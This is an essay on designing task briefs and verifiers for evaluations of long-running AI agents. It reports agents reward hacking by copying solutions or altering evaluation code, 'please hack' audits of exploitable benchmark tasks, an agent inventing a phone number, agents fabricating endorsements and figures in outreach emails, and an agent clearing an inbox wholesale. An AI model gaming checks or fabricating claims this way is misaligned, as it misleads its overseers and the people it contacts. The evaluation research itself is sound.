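# Writing task briefs for evaluations of long-running AI agents

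## What a task brief is and how it can fail to teach anything

A task brief is the set of instructions an experimenter gives an AI agent before leaving it to work. It covers the goal, the resources, the limits, when to stop, when to ask for help, and how someone will judge the result. Researchers run agents under such briefs for hours, days or weeks to find out what the agents can do, or how they behave when nobody is directing them. If the brief is badly written, the researchers may learn nothing, even if the agent follows it exactly.

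In 2025, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the goal of reaching "inbox zero", an empty email inbox, and it archived every message at once. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts this among the stranger results of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents with their own computers pursue goals that the staff set. The agent met its goal, but nobody learned whether it could read an email from a stranger, decide if it deserved an answer and write a sensible reply.

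Tekofsky gives no date, but the episode probably belongs to the week of 8 December 2025. That week's opening message, which appears in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), suggested inbox zero as a side-quest because people had written to some of the agents and wanted to get in touch. The side-quest was meant to encourage correspondence, but its target was a count of messages. According to an AI-written summary of the week, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 responded by building elaborate systems for managing their contacts. AI Digest, which runs the Village, meant the side-quest as a suggestion, not a test. But a researcher who wanted to test how agents handle email, and who wrote only "reach inbox zero", would have learned little from the result.

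### The parts of a brief

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It uses a tool, such as a browser or a command line, reads the result and takes another step, until it stops or is interrupted. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. The verifier decides whether the agent reached the goal, and can be a test program, another model or a person.

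The brief is usually more than the one message an experimenter types. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that instructions also come from the scaffold and from the company that provides the model. Instructions from these sources sometimes conflict, and it can take some effort to work out afterwards exactly what the agent read.

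Two published tasks show how differently experimenters can fill in the parts of a brief. The first, from *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), was to install Windows XP in a virtual machine. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) for agents that work at the command line. The second, from *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it published on Apple's App Store.

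A brief starts with the goal. Bercovich named the administrator account, the location of the virtual disk and the state the machine should be running in at the end. This goal is specific enough that two judges would agree on whether the agent reached it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly describes a good task as one where two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict. An open-ended goal, such as "raise money for charity", leaves the agent to decide what counts as success or how far to go. The App Store task combines the two kinds of goal. Anyone can confirm that an app is on sale, but the word "simple" left the agent to decide nearly everything about the app. Kapoor and colleagues did this on purpose, because they cared much more about Apple's submission process than about the programming.

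Resources are the files, accounts, tools and money the agent can use. Bercovich supplied the installation disc image and a way to obtain the licence key. The App Store agent had a Mac virtual machine and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme.

Limits cover time, spending and forbidden actions. The Windows task had a two-hour limit, and the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes of that. Bercovich considers it unfair to restrict an agent's computing resources without saying so in the instructions, but announcing a limit can also change how agents behave. When the Terminal-Bench team told agents how many minutes remained, the agents began to act irrationally near the end. Experimenters often realize that they should have forbidden something only after an agent has done it. Tekofsky describes agents that tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims,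 after which the staff told them not to send unsolicited messages.

A stopping rule can be a described end state, a cap on steps, time or cost, or the agent's judgement that it has finished. Bercovich told the agent its job was complete when the Windows login screen appeared. In the App Store run, the end depended on Apple, which took ten days to approve the app. The agent spent about $25 building and submitting the app and roughly $975 checking whether the review was over.

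Kapoor and colleagues let the agent ask for help and counted how often people had to step in. They separated the cases that Apple's rules or a software crash made unavoidable from those that reflected a weakness of the agent. They also told the agent that they were evaluating it, that unnecessary requests would count against it, and that it could freely hand over certain obstacles, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They feared that without this explanation the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should.

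Practice varies in how much the agent is told about how its work will be judged. Bercovich would describe the desired result and leave out how the tests work. Anthropic wants the description to make clear everything the verifier checks. The two rules are compatible, since an experimenter can state every requirement and still keep the tests hidden.

Some of what the experimenter should write down is not for the agent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used to pay outsiders for task ideas. Besides the prompt, the checklist in METR's *Specification* covers what the task is designed to test, which steps are likely to be the bottlenecks, how long a person would need and at what cost, how scoring works, and whether someone has to watch.

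### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. In an experiment, capability is how well the agent performs when it tries and is well equipped, and propensity is how it behaves when it has a choice. Either can cause a failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, and that traits such as risk aversion or a readiness to make claims about things they knew nothing about predicted the differences. Measuring capability is also no substitute for measuring propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

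A brief for measuring capability should draw out the agent's best effort, so it should remove accidental obstacles and give the agent no reason to hold back. METR's *Desiderata* gives the example of a model that refuses a realistic hacking task on ethical grounds, which hides whether it could have done the task. METR's remedy was a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as finding and fixing a weakness in a website that runs only on the agent's own machine. The task collection described in METR's *Resources* was also meant to avoid cases where the score depended heavily on a model's "disposition".

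A propensity evaluation studies only that disposition, so the brief has to leave the agent a real choice. An experimenter who pushes the agent towards an action, or gives it a role that calls for the action, may be measuring obedience instead. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) treats role-play, ambiguous instructions and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) as confounding factors in such tests.

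The App Store run shows how a brief can suit a test of capability but make honesty harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues argue that telling the agent about the evaluation did no harm to the test of capability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown it can do so whether or not it knew people were watching. But when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it. This is much harder to interpret as evidence about honesty, because the agent had learned that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and the team concedes that this may have encouraged it to make something up. The inbox episode is nearly worthless as evidence of skill with email, but it does show that this model, when free to choose its approach, once took the easiest route available.

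### Four kinds of uninformative result

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test that lacks it can pass a weak agent or fail a strong one. A long run has this problem when success was certain, failure was certain, the agent could pass the check without doing the work, or nobody had said beforehand what either outcome would mean.

If an agent is certain to succeed at a task, the experimenter learns nothing new when it does. Such a success is one form of trivial completion, a result that satisfies the wording of the brief but either was nearly certain in advance or avoids the difficulty the experimenter cared about. The rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench, which Bercovich quotes, exclude any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, including simple compilers and operating systems. Easy tests are still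 useful. Anthropic keeps sets of tasks that its agents should pass almost every time, because a drop in the score shows that a change has broken something. That is a good reason to rerun a cheap test after every change, but it doesn't justify spending $1,000 on a single run.

A task that no agent can pass is easier to miss, because a low score looks like a finding about the agent. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In one example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, the instructions ask for a script without saying where to put it, but the test checks only one location. Such errors can distort a whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…,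 that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could have reproduced their results exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because the scaffold and the tasks changed together, the scores do not show how much each change contributed, but the model was not the cause of most of the apparent inability.

This problem is worse in longer tasks. METR gives the example of an agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts. If it gets stuck on an early part, it may score as though it could do none of them. Bercovich therefore reads the record of every failed run to find out whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair.

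Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the work the check was meant to detect. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents copied a solution from a later version of the same code, looked up the answers online, or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents in which over 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking. Sometimes a small change to the brief fixes the problem. METR considered a task in which the agent had to analyse digital evidence and answer yes or no, which it could do by guessing. The better version asks for a random ten-character string hidden in the evidence. Where no such fix is possible, the experimenter has to rely on log analysis, in which people or other models read the full record of an agent's steps, because the final state may not show whether the agent did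 the work. An empty inbox, for example, looks the same whether the agent dealt with each message or just cleared them all.

Even when an agent genuinely succeeds at a hard task, people can disagree about what the success shows. Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a group of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into something a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile the Linux kernel. Some readers saw months of expert engineering done in days. Others looked at the project's public list of faults, where the first entry reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional beginner's program. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of their paper, attribute the disagreement to the project not stating what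 it was meant to test. The result was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but much less so as a test of whether they can produce software that people would want to use.

METR had a rule that a task, for its purposes, should be "scary if an agent succeeds" or "comforting if an agent fails". A task needs to meet only one of these conditions. One that is so hard that failure proves little may still be worth setting if success would be alarming. The rule excludes tasks whose author cannot say, before the run, which result would change anyone's mind.

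### Why the brief matters more now

Agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When METR wrote its criteria, with GPT-4 as its example of a current model, it wanted tasks that would take a professional six to eight hours, and at most about 40. The compiler project ran for two weeks. Costs have also grown. The long runs that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. An experimenter can find and correct a fault in a brief and start again if the test takes a few minutes, but may not get a second attempt if it costs $20,000.

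Experimenters are increasingly unable to rely on older tests, because the leading models have nearly solved many of them. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, scores passed 80% after about a year of rapid gains, according to Anthropic. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the model has saturated many of the company's most objective evaluations. Experimenters therefore have to write longer and harder tasks, and they disagree about what kind.

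Bercovich and Anthropic want a precise goal with an automatic check that an agent can pass only by solving the problem. Tekofsky and the AI Village team set broad goals, or let the agents choose their own, to bring out behaviour that a narrower test would miss. Kapoor and colleagues argue for "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long, messy, real-world task once or a few times and people judge it mainly by closely reading what it did.

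## The case for a precise goal with an automatic check

People who favour precise goals want the brief to describe one end state, leave the method to the agent, and have a program check whether the agent reached it. Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a July follow-up to the April guideline on Terminal-Bench tasks, makes Anthropic's two-expert rule stricter by having each expert read the description and write a program to check the result. If the goal is well specified, any solution that passes one expert's program will also pass the other's. A goal like "make this game more fun" fails the rule because the two experts would be unlikely to write the same check.

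Anyone can run a good automatic check on next year's model and compare the scores, without having to trust the experimenter's opinion of what an agent produced. The check can also help the agent during a long run, because an agent that works for days with nobody watching needs a way to find out whether its last change made things better or worse.

### METR's rules for task authors

METR set out much of this view in 2024 in the guide for its task bounty programme, which it has since paused. METR wanted a set of tasks that would give a fairly continuous measure of an agent's ability to get things done in the world, so the tasks had to be spread evenly over the range of difficulty. With only easy and very hard tasks, scores would rise quickly, stall and then rise quickly again, and nobody could extrapolate from them.

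METR also set conditions for individual tasks. They should not be hard for incidental reasons, such as a confusing set-up or an artificial restriction. Each should have at most one large hard step, in case the agent gets stuck early. No solution should be published online, because a model might have memorised it. A program should score the result from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success, so that a very competent agent scores above 0.9 and a very incompetent one no more than 0.1. METR advised against using a language model as the grader where possible, because it is hard to test that it will score every possible answer correctly.

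The guide teaches mostly by rewriting bad tasks:

| Original task | Problem | METR's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably trained on Python's own source code | Write an interpreter for a new and obscure language |
| Train a classifier and submit its predictions | The agent could make the predictions itself | Train a classifier, which the scoring program then runs on data the agent cannot see |
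| Create a video game that people can play | A person has to play it to score it | Create a payment processing system that passes automatic tests |

The first two replacements still test what the original was meant to test, and do it better. For the third, METR replaced a game with a payment system, which is much easier to check but doesn't show whether an agent can make something that people want to play.

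Agents can now do tasks longer than the six to eight hours of human work that the guide covers. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. The rules about hidden solutions and automatic scoring still apply to projects of that size. The limit of one hard step is more difficult to keep, because weeks of work nearly always contain several.

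### Testing an agent instead of helping it

Bercovich thinks most people make the mistake of writing test tasks the way they write prompts. People writing a prompt want the agent to succeed, so they repeat the important points, add examples and give hints. A test should measure whether the agent can succeed without that help. Bercovich compares a test task to an interview question for a principal engineer, who has to deliver the answer alone.

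Many of the bad tasks that Bercovich sees as a reviewer come from this confusion. The most common fault is an instruction written by a language model, which tends to be long, over-structured and apparently designed to make success as likely as possible. Human authors also often prescribe too much, listing the steps when they should describe the result. Bercovich argues for brevity more because of the check than because of the agent, since every extra word may introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't cover. Bercovich admits to holding this opinion more strongly than the typical Terminal-Bench reviewer.

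Other tasks are hard for dull reasons. An agent may fail because it put a dollar sign in a field where the tests expected a plain number, which Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. Or the task writer may have relied on information the agent can't get. This often shows only in the reference solution, the worked answer that the task writer submits to prove the task is possible. If the task is to diagnose a fault and the reference solution repairs it without first looking for it, the task writer probably used inside knowledge.

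The tests themselves can be wrong. Bercovich describes one that checked for a particular software library, although the instructions never asked for it. Another task required file permissions that let only certain people perform certain operations. One group of tests checked this fairly by trying the operations, but a second group inspected the permission settings directly and might have rejected a different arrangement that worked equally well. To catch such errors, *Good Benchmarks* suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the instructions and running the agent again. If the agent now passes, the difficulty was in finding the method. If it still fails, the task's author should suspect the tests.

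Bercovich's own Windows XP task shows that a short brief can require a lot of work. The instruction is a few short paragraphs long and doesn't warn the agent that the Windows installer normally stops to ask the user questions. The agent has to discover that it needs a modified installation disc with a file that answers dozens of those questions in advance. If one answer is missing, the installer stops and waits for mouse clicks. The agent then has to watch the virtual disk until it passes one gigabyte and stops growing, which shows that the installation has finished, and restart the machine without the disc.

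Bercovich's verifier searches the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 Windows files. Those files alone would not prove that Windows starts, so the verifier also takes a screenshot and checks that it is at least 85% similar to reference pictures of the login screen. Because a login screen would not prove that the agent had created the right account, the verifier also looks on the disk for the new administrator account's picture.

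Even this brief partly constrains the method. It names the virtual machine software and asks for a remote viewing service, which Bercovich included to watch the installation. The account picture exists only if particular set-up scripts have run, so an agent that created the account another way might fail. The task never entered the first official Terminal-Bench collection because it took so long to run.

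### Asking agents to cheat

The author of a check also needs to know whether an agent can pass it without doing the work. Bercovich recommends a "please hack" run, in which the agent gets the normal task plus an invitation to bypass the check. People then read the record of any run that succeeded and repair the task before release. Bercovich has automated this step for every task contributors propose to Terminal-Bench.

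Bercovich, Segal and colleagues used this method in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the five-benchmark audit that Bercovich's guideline cites. In more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, they found 395 tasks that looked vulnerable. A second, more thorough round with three leading models confirmed 331, or about 18% of all tasks, with rates from 13% to 24% across the five benchmarks. A later paper by a team working on repairs, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), puts the number of vulnerable tasks at 323.

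The agents had instructions to cheat, so these figures measure how many verifiers an agent could defeat if it tried, not how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. The figures may be too low, because the trials could reveal only the weaknesses that these models found. Bercovich argues that a benchmark has to withstand cheating even if today's models don't cheat.

Reading the logs helps catch cheating, but it misses some cases. When Bercovich and colleagues gave a language model the full records, including the agents' written reasoning, it caught 82% of the cheating runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. When they gave it only the actions, it caught 44%. An experimenter who plans to rely on log analysis should therefore save the agent's reasoning along with its commands.

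### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The best-known long run under a precise goal produced a C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking his agents to write an optimising compiler from scratch, without outside components. It had to be compatible with GCC, an existing compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He specified a few features of the design but gave no detail on how to build them. Earlier models had struggled with the same project. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real program, so success with the next model, Opus 4.6, was far from certain.

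Sixteen agents worked in parallel on a shared codebase. Each ran in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track progress and continue until the result was perfect. No agent was in charge. Each chose its own work, usually whatever seemed the most obvious next problem, and claimed it by writing a small text file that kept the others from starting on it. Because each session began with no memory of earlier ones, Carlini also told the agents to keep detailed notes for later sessions.

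The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000. Carlini reports that the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He explains that the verifier had to be nearly perfect because an agent left alone will solve whatever problem the tests pose, even if it is the wrong one. He collected good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests for the mistakes he saw the agents make. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic testing of every change.

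Compiling the Linux kernel caused a different problem. When there were hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failing one. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it broke, the program could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for a different bug. The goal of compiling the kernel was already precise, but a single pass or fail result gave the agents almost no information they could use.

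### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Tom Adamczewski, David Owen and David Rein, builds its whole task on this use of a reference. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the benchmark as a joint project of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR, which also gave a grant. The agent has to rewrite an existing program from scratch. It can run the original any number of times, see the output, and read the documentation and some example tests, but it can't access the source code or the internet. The 25 programs include cryptography tools, interpreters and software for biologists.

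Two paragraphs are enough for the brief, even though they can't describe every behaviour of such a program, because the agent can settle any doubt by running the original. The verifier checks that the two programs' outputs match exactly on hundreds or thousands of test cases. On average the agent never sees 34% of those cases, so it cannot pass by storing the right answers in a table. Epoch AI also scores the agent's program on a separate system without the original program. When the team told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current version.

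In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which does not count as solving the task because MirrorCode requires a perfect score. Epoch AI notes this and calls the result near-perfect. On METR's older scale from 0 to 1, the same run would have scored close to 1, which is a good reason to publish the share of tests passed next to the verdict.

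The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when MirrorCode came out in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes the team's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Newer models have since appeared, but Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. The 19-day run cost $2,600. For its regular rankings, Epoch AI now allows seven days per attempt and runs every task three times.

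METR's worry about published solutions applies to MirrorCode too, because the originals are mostly open-source programs and the models have probably seen their code in training. The team screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it, and failed on some where the signs were clear. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole, but Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped. The worry is stronger for the compiler. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, thinks the design makes it clear that the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, another major compiler project. Under METR's guide, the task would have been to write a compiler for a language that nobody had used before.

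### Passing tests and doing usable work

The main objection is that work can pass every test and still be of little use. Some of the best evidence for this comes from METR, whose own guide had asked for automatic scoring.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the original programmers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR staff examined 15 submissions by hand and found that the project could not have adopted any of them as they stood. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the typical task took the original programmers.

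This was a small study of one model. The margin of error on the 38% was 19 percentage points either way, the reviewers did not work on the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told whether a person or a model had written them. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before.

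The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR measured the models against that figure instead of 100%. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic grader. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, but they rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the problem.

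METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR also expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults, so the brief was partly at fault, along with the verifier. If the brief doesn't tell an agent to follow the project's conventions, a patch that ignores them is weak evidence about what the agent can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact gap is out of date.

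Some gap persists with much stronger models. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

### What the compiler proved

People who examined the compiler ran into the same difficulty. Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, calls it a milestone and compares it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He also found design choices that seemed aimed more at passing tests than at handling C in general, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite.

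Other reviewers found specific gaps. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, praises the organisation of the code and reports that the compiler handled many obscure features of the language. Its big weakness was that it missed many errors a C compiler must report, such as two conflicting declarations of the same name. A test suite made only of valid programs would not reveal this.

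The other weakness was the speed of the compiled programs. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler, but he acknowledges that its programs ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisation switched off. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), on the blog harshanu.space, found that changing the optimisation setting made no difference to the output. A version of SQLite built with the agents' compiler gave correct answers but took over two hours on a benchmark that GCC's unoptimised version finished in ten seconds. A single query accounted for about 98% of the two hours, so the total overstates the general slowdown. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, found an average performance loss of more than 70% on a standard set of eight programs.

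Carlini's account describes many tests of whether programs compile and run correctly, but none of how fast they run. Some of the compiler's weakness was probably due to the model rather than the tests, since he assigned one agent to make the compiled programs efficient and tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations without fully succeeding.

Even the headline result depends on the details. The agents' compiler produced code too large for one early stage of booting an ordinary PC, so it used GCC for that stage. In a test reported on harshanu.space, the compiler got through all 2,844 C files of the kernel for such a machine without an error, but the step that joins them into one program failed. Carlini's agents were still changing the code at the time, which may explain why his result was different. The well-known "hello world" failure happened because the compiler did not look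 in the right folder for two standard files on a fresh Linux installation.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects the public argument, which was partly about who deserved the credit. One critic pointed out that a human engineer had kept redesigning the tests and working around the agents' difficulties. This matches Carlini's own account, and the $20,000 cost does not include his time. The run is good evidence of what a team of agents can build when an expert keeps improving the verifier, but much weaker evidence of what they would have built from the brief alone.

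Kapoor and colleagues blamed the dispute on the project's failure to state what it was testing, which is only partly fair. Carlini wrote that the project was a capability benchmark, meant to find what models could "just barely achieve". But he set no standard for speed or for catching errors, so his readers supplied their own.

### Better checks

Defenders of precise goals can answer that most of these faults call for better checks. Shape of Code suggests extending the compiler's test suite with a free collection of tests that covers the 80 rules in the C standard whose violation a compiler must report. Carlini could also have set a maximum running time for a few standard programs. Neither check would have required anyone to judge the result.

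Agents can now help find gaps in tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), OpenAI's Codex received a problem statement and one correct solution, and looked for inputs that would expose faults in programs the official tests had accepted. It found faults in 589 of the 20,375 programs. Five agents together found faults in 906, more than 4%, so using only one would miss many.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* repeatedly has one agent try to defeat a verifier and another repair it. On KernelBench, a programming benchmark, this cut the success rate of known ways of cheating from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%, probably because weaknesses in Terminal-Bench tend to be specific to one task, as Bercovich and colleagues had observed, so repairing one does little for the others. Human review has also helped on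 Terminal-Bench. The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1 after comments from the community, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

Adding tests does not always improve a check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. An author who responds to METR's findings by adding many requirements may start rejecting good work.

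Some developers have tried to include quality in the score. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also takes into account a judge's assessment of taste and the design preferences for each task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5%, but a higher tasteful rate, 29.1%. The highest tasteful rate Snorkel AI has listed since then is 34.7%.

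A grader that judges taste is very different from the automatic check that this view began with. METR advised against model graders, and Terminal-Bench allows them only in rare cases where the task's author can show that they practically never make a mistake. Nobody can show that for taste, because experts disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. If two maintainers each wrote a program to recognise an acceptable patch, the programs would probably differ. By Bercovich's rule, "write a patch that the maintainers will accept" is therefore not a well-specified goal, although programmers on such projects have to do it every day.

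## The case for broad goals and self-chosen goals

Much ordinary work has goals that fail Bercovich's two-expert test. A charity wants to reduce poverty and a shop wants more customers, and part of the job is deciding what would count as progress. Supporters of broad goals for agents argue that an experimenter who describes the end state exactly has already made that decision for the agent. The run will show whether the agent can reach the target, but not which target it would have chosen, what it does when it gets stuck, or where it drifts when nobody corrects it.

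In September 2025 the AI Village staff asked their agents to "design, run and write up" an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky reports that the agents invented a design and recruited 39 people, but had no control condition to compare the results with. A check that covered only the number of participants and the existence of a written report might have passed this work. The agents would probably have included a control group if told to, but the staff would not then have learned that the agents could spend two weeks on an experiment whose results could not be used to answer the research question.

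### Inside the AI Village

From April to December 2025 the staff set 16 goals for 19 models from five companies. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours of running time. Every agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours each weekday, and by early 2026 it had 11 agents working four hours.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, before each action an agent reads a short account of its situation and tools, its own notes, and the latest events in the chat and on its computer. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with only those notes, which carry over from one goal to the next. Staff send each goal as a chat message, usually on a Monday, and the standing instructions repeat it. In a typical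 week, staff send one to four more messages. They sometimes step in when the agents badly misread a goal, but often hold back to see how far the agents will diverge.

The project has kept growing. In June 2026 Binksmith said it had more than 15 agents and cost about $10,000 a month. The working day has since doubled to eight hours, according to the AI Village newsletter's FAQ, and Kozobarich counts 27 agents in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The staff usually keep the best model from each leading developer in one chat room and the others in a second, so that weaker agents don't distract the stronger ones.

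In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat. With their help, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, a goal the staff returned to in 2026, and drew 23 people to an event in a park. After the staff closed the chat to viewers, one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. The agents also failed in ways that few people would have thought to test for. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents accepted it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped and published a plea for help, but it was only clicking in the wrong places. Tekofsky did not see the same failures in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

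Tekofsky calls such results "existence proofs". They show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often. The Village usually has only one copy of each model, so a habit may come from the model or from something that copy once wrote in its notes.

The staff's kickoff messages are the best record of what they asked for. Claude models wrote the weekly accounts on the Village's public timeline, and these accounts carry a warning that they may contain errors. They show roughly what happened, but the poverty and chess weeks show why nobody should rely on the judgements in them.

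### Reducing poverty by email

On 20 October 2025 the agents received the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The kickoff message, in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), encouraged them to work on nothing else until the next goal, "unless you manage to eradicate global poverty!" It set no budget or measure of success. Language models with web accounts could most easily interpret the goal as building a website. Claude Opus 4.1 made a tool that tells people which welfare benefits they may qualify for, and the Claude agents then set out to promote it to charities.

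Tekofsky's figure of about 300 attempted emails covers both this goal and the next one, creating a popular daily puzzle game. The AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, traces how the emails came to be false. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two agents to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it and that this was "social proof".

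The claim grew over dozens of emails. In different versions, Heifer had found the tool valuable, a senior director had tested it, or the charity had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, but it later described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its notes at the time contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof.

In the puzzle week, most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first but started inventing things after five to ten, with no misread reply to explain it. They told journalists that teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials and usage figures. The only reason it recorded for the figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven and made some of the same false claims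 as the Claudes. The Claudes also invented most of the addresses they wrote to, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The staff learned almost nothing from these two weeks about whether agents can reduce poverty. They did learn that the agents tended to make things up in promotional writing, which nobody had set out to test. It is harder to say whether the agents meant to deceive. As of November, the staff had found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did.

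The machine-written account of the poverty weeks describes the email campaign as "genuine strategic thinking with professional execution" but doesn't mention that the claims in the emails were false.

### Winning at chess with a chess engine

The goal for the week of 15 December was "Compete against each other in an online chess tournament". The easiest way for an agent to win at chess is to let a chess program choose its moves. Tekofsky reports that only agents that used Stockfish, a free program that plays far better than any person, won by checkmate. One of them was DeepSeek-V3.2, which Tekofsky names as the tournament winner.

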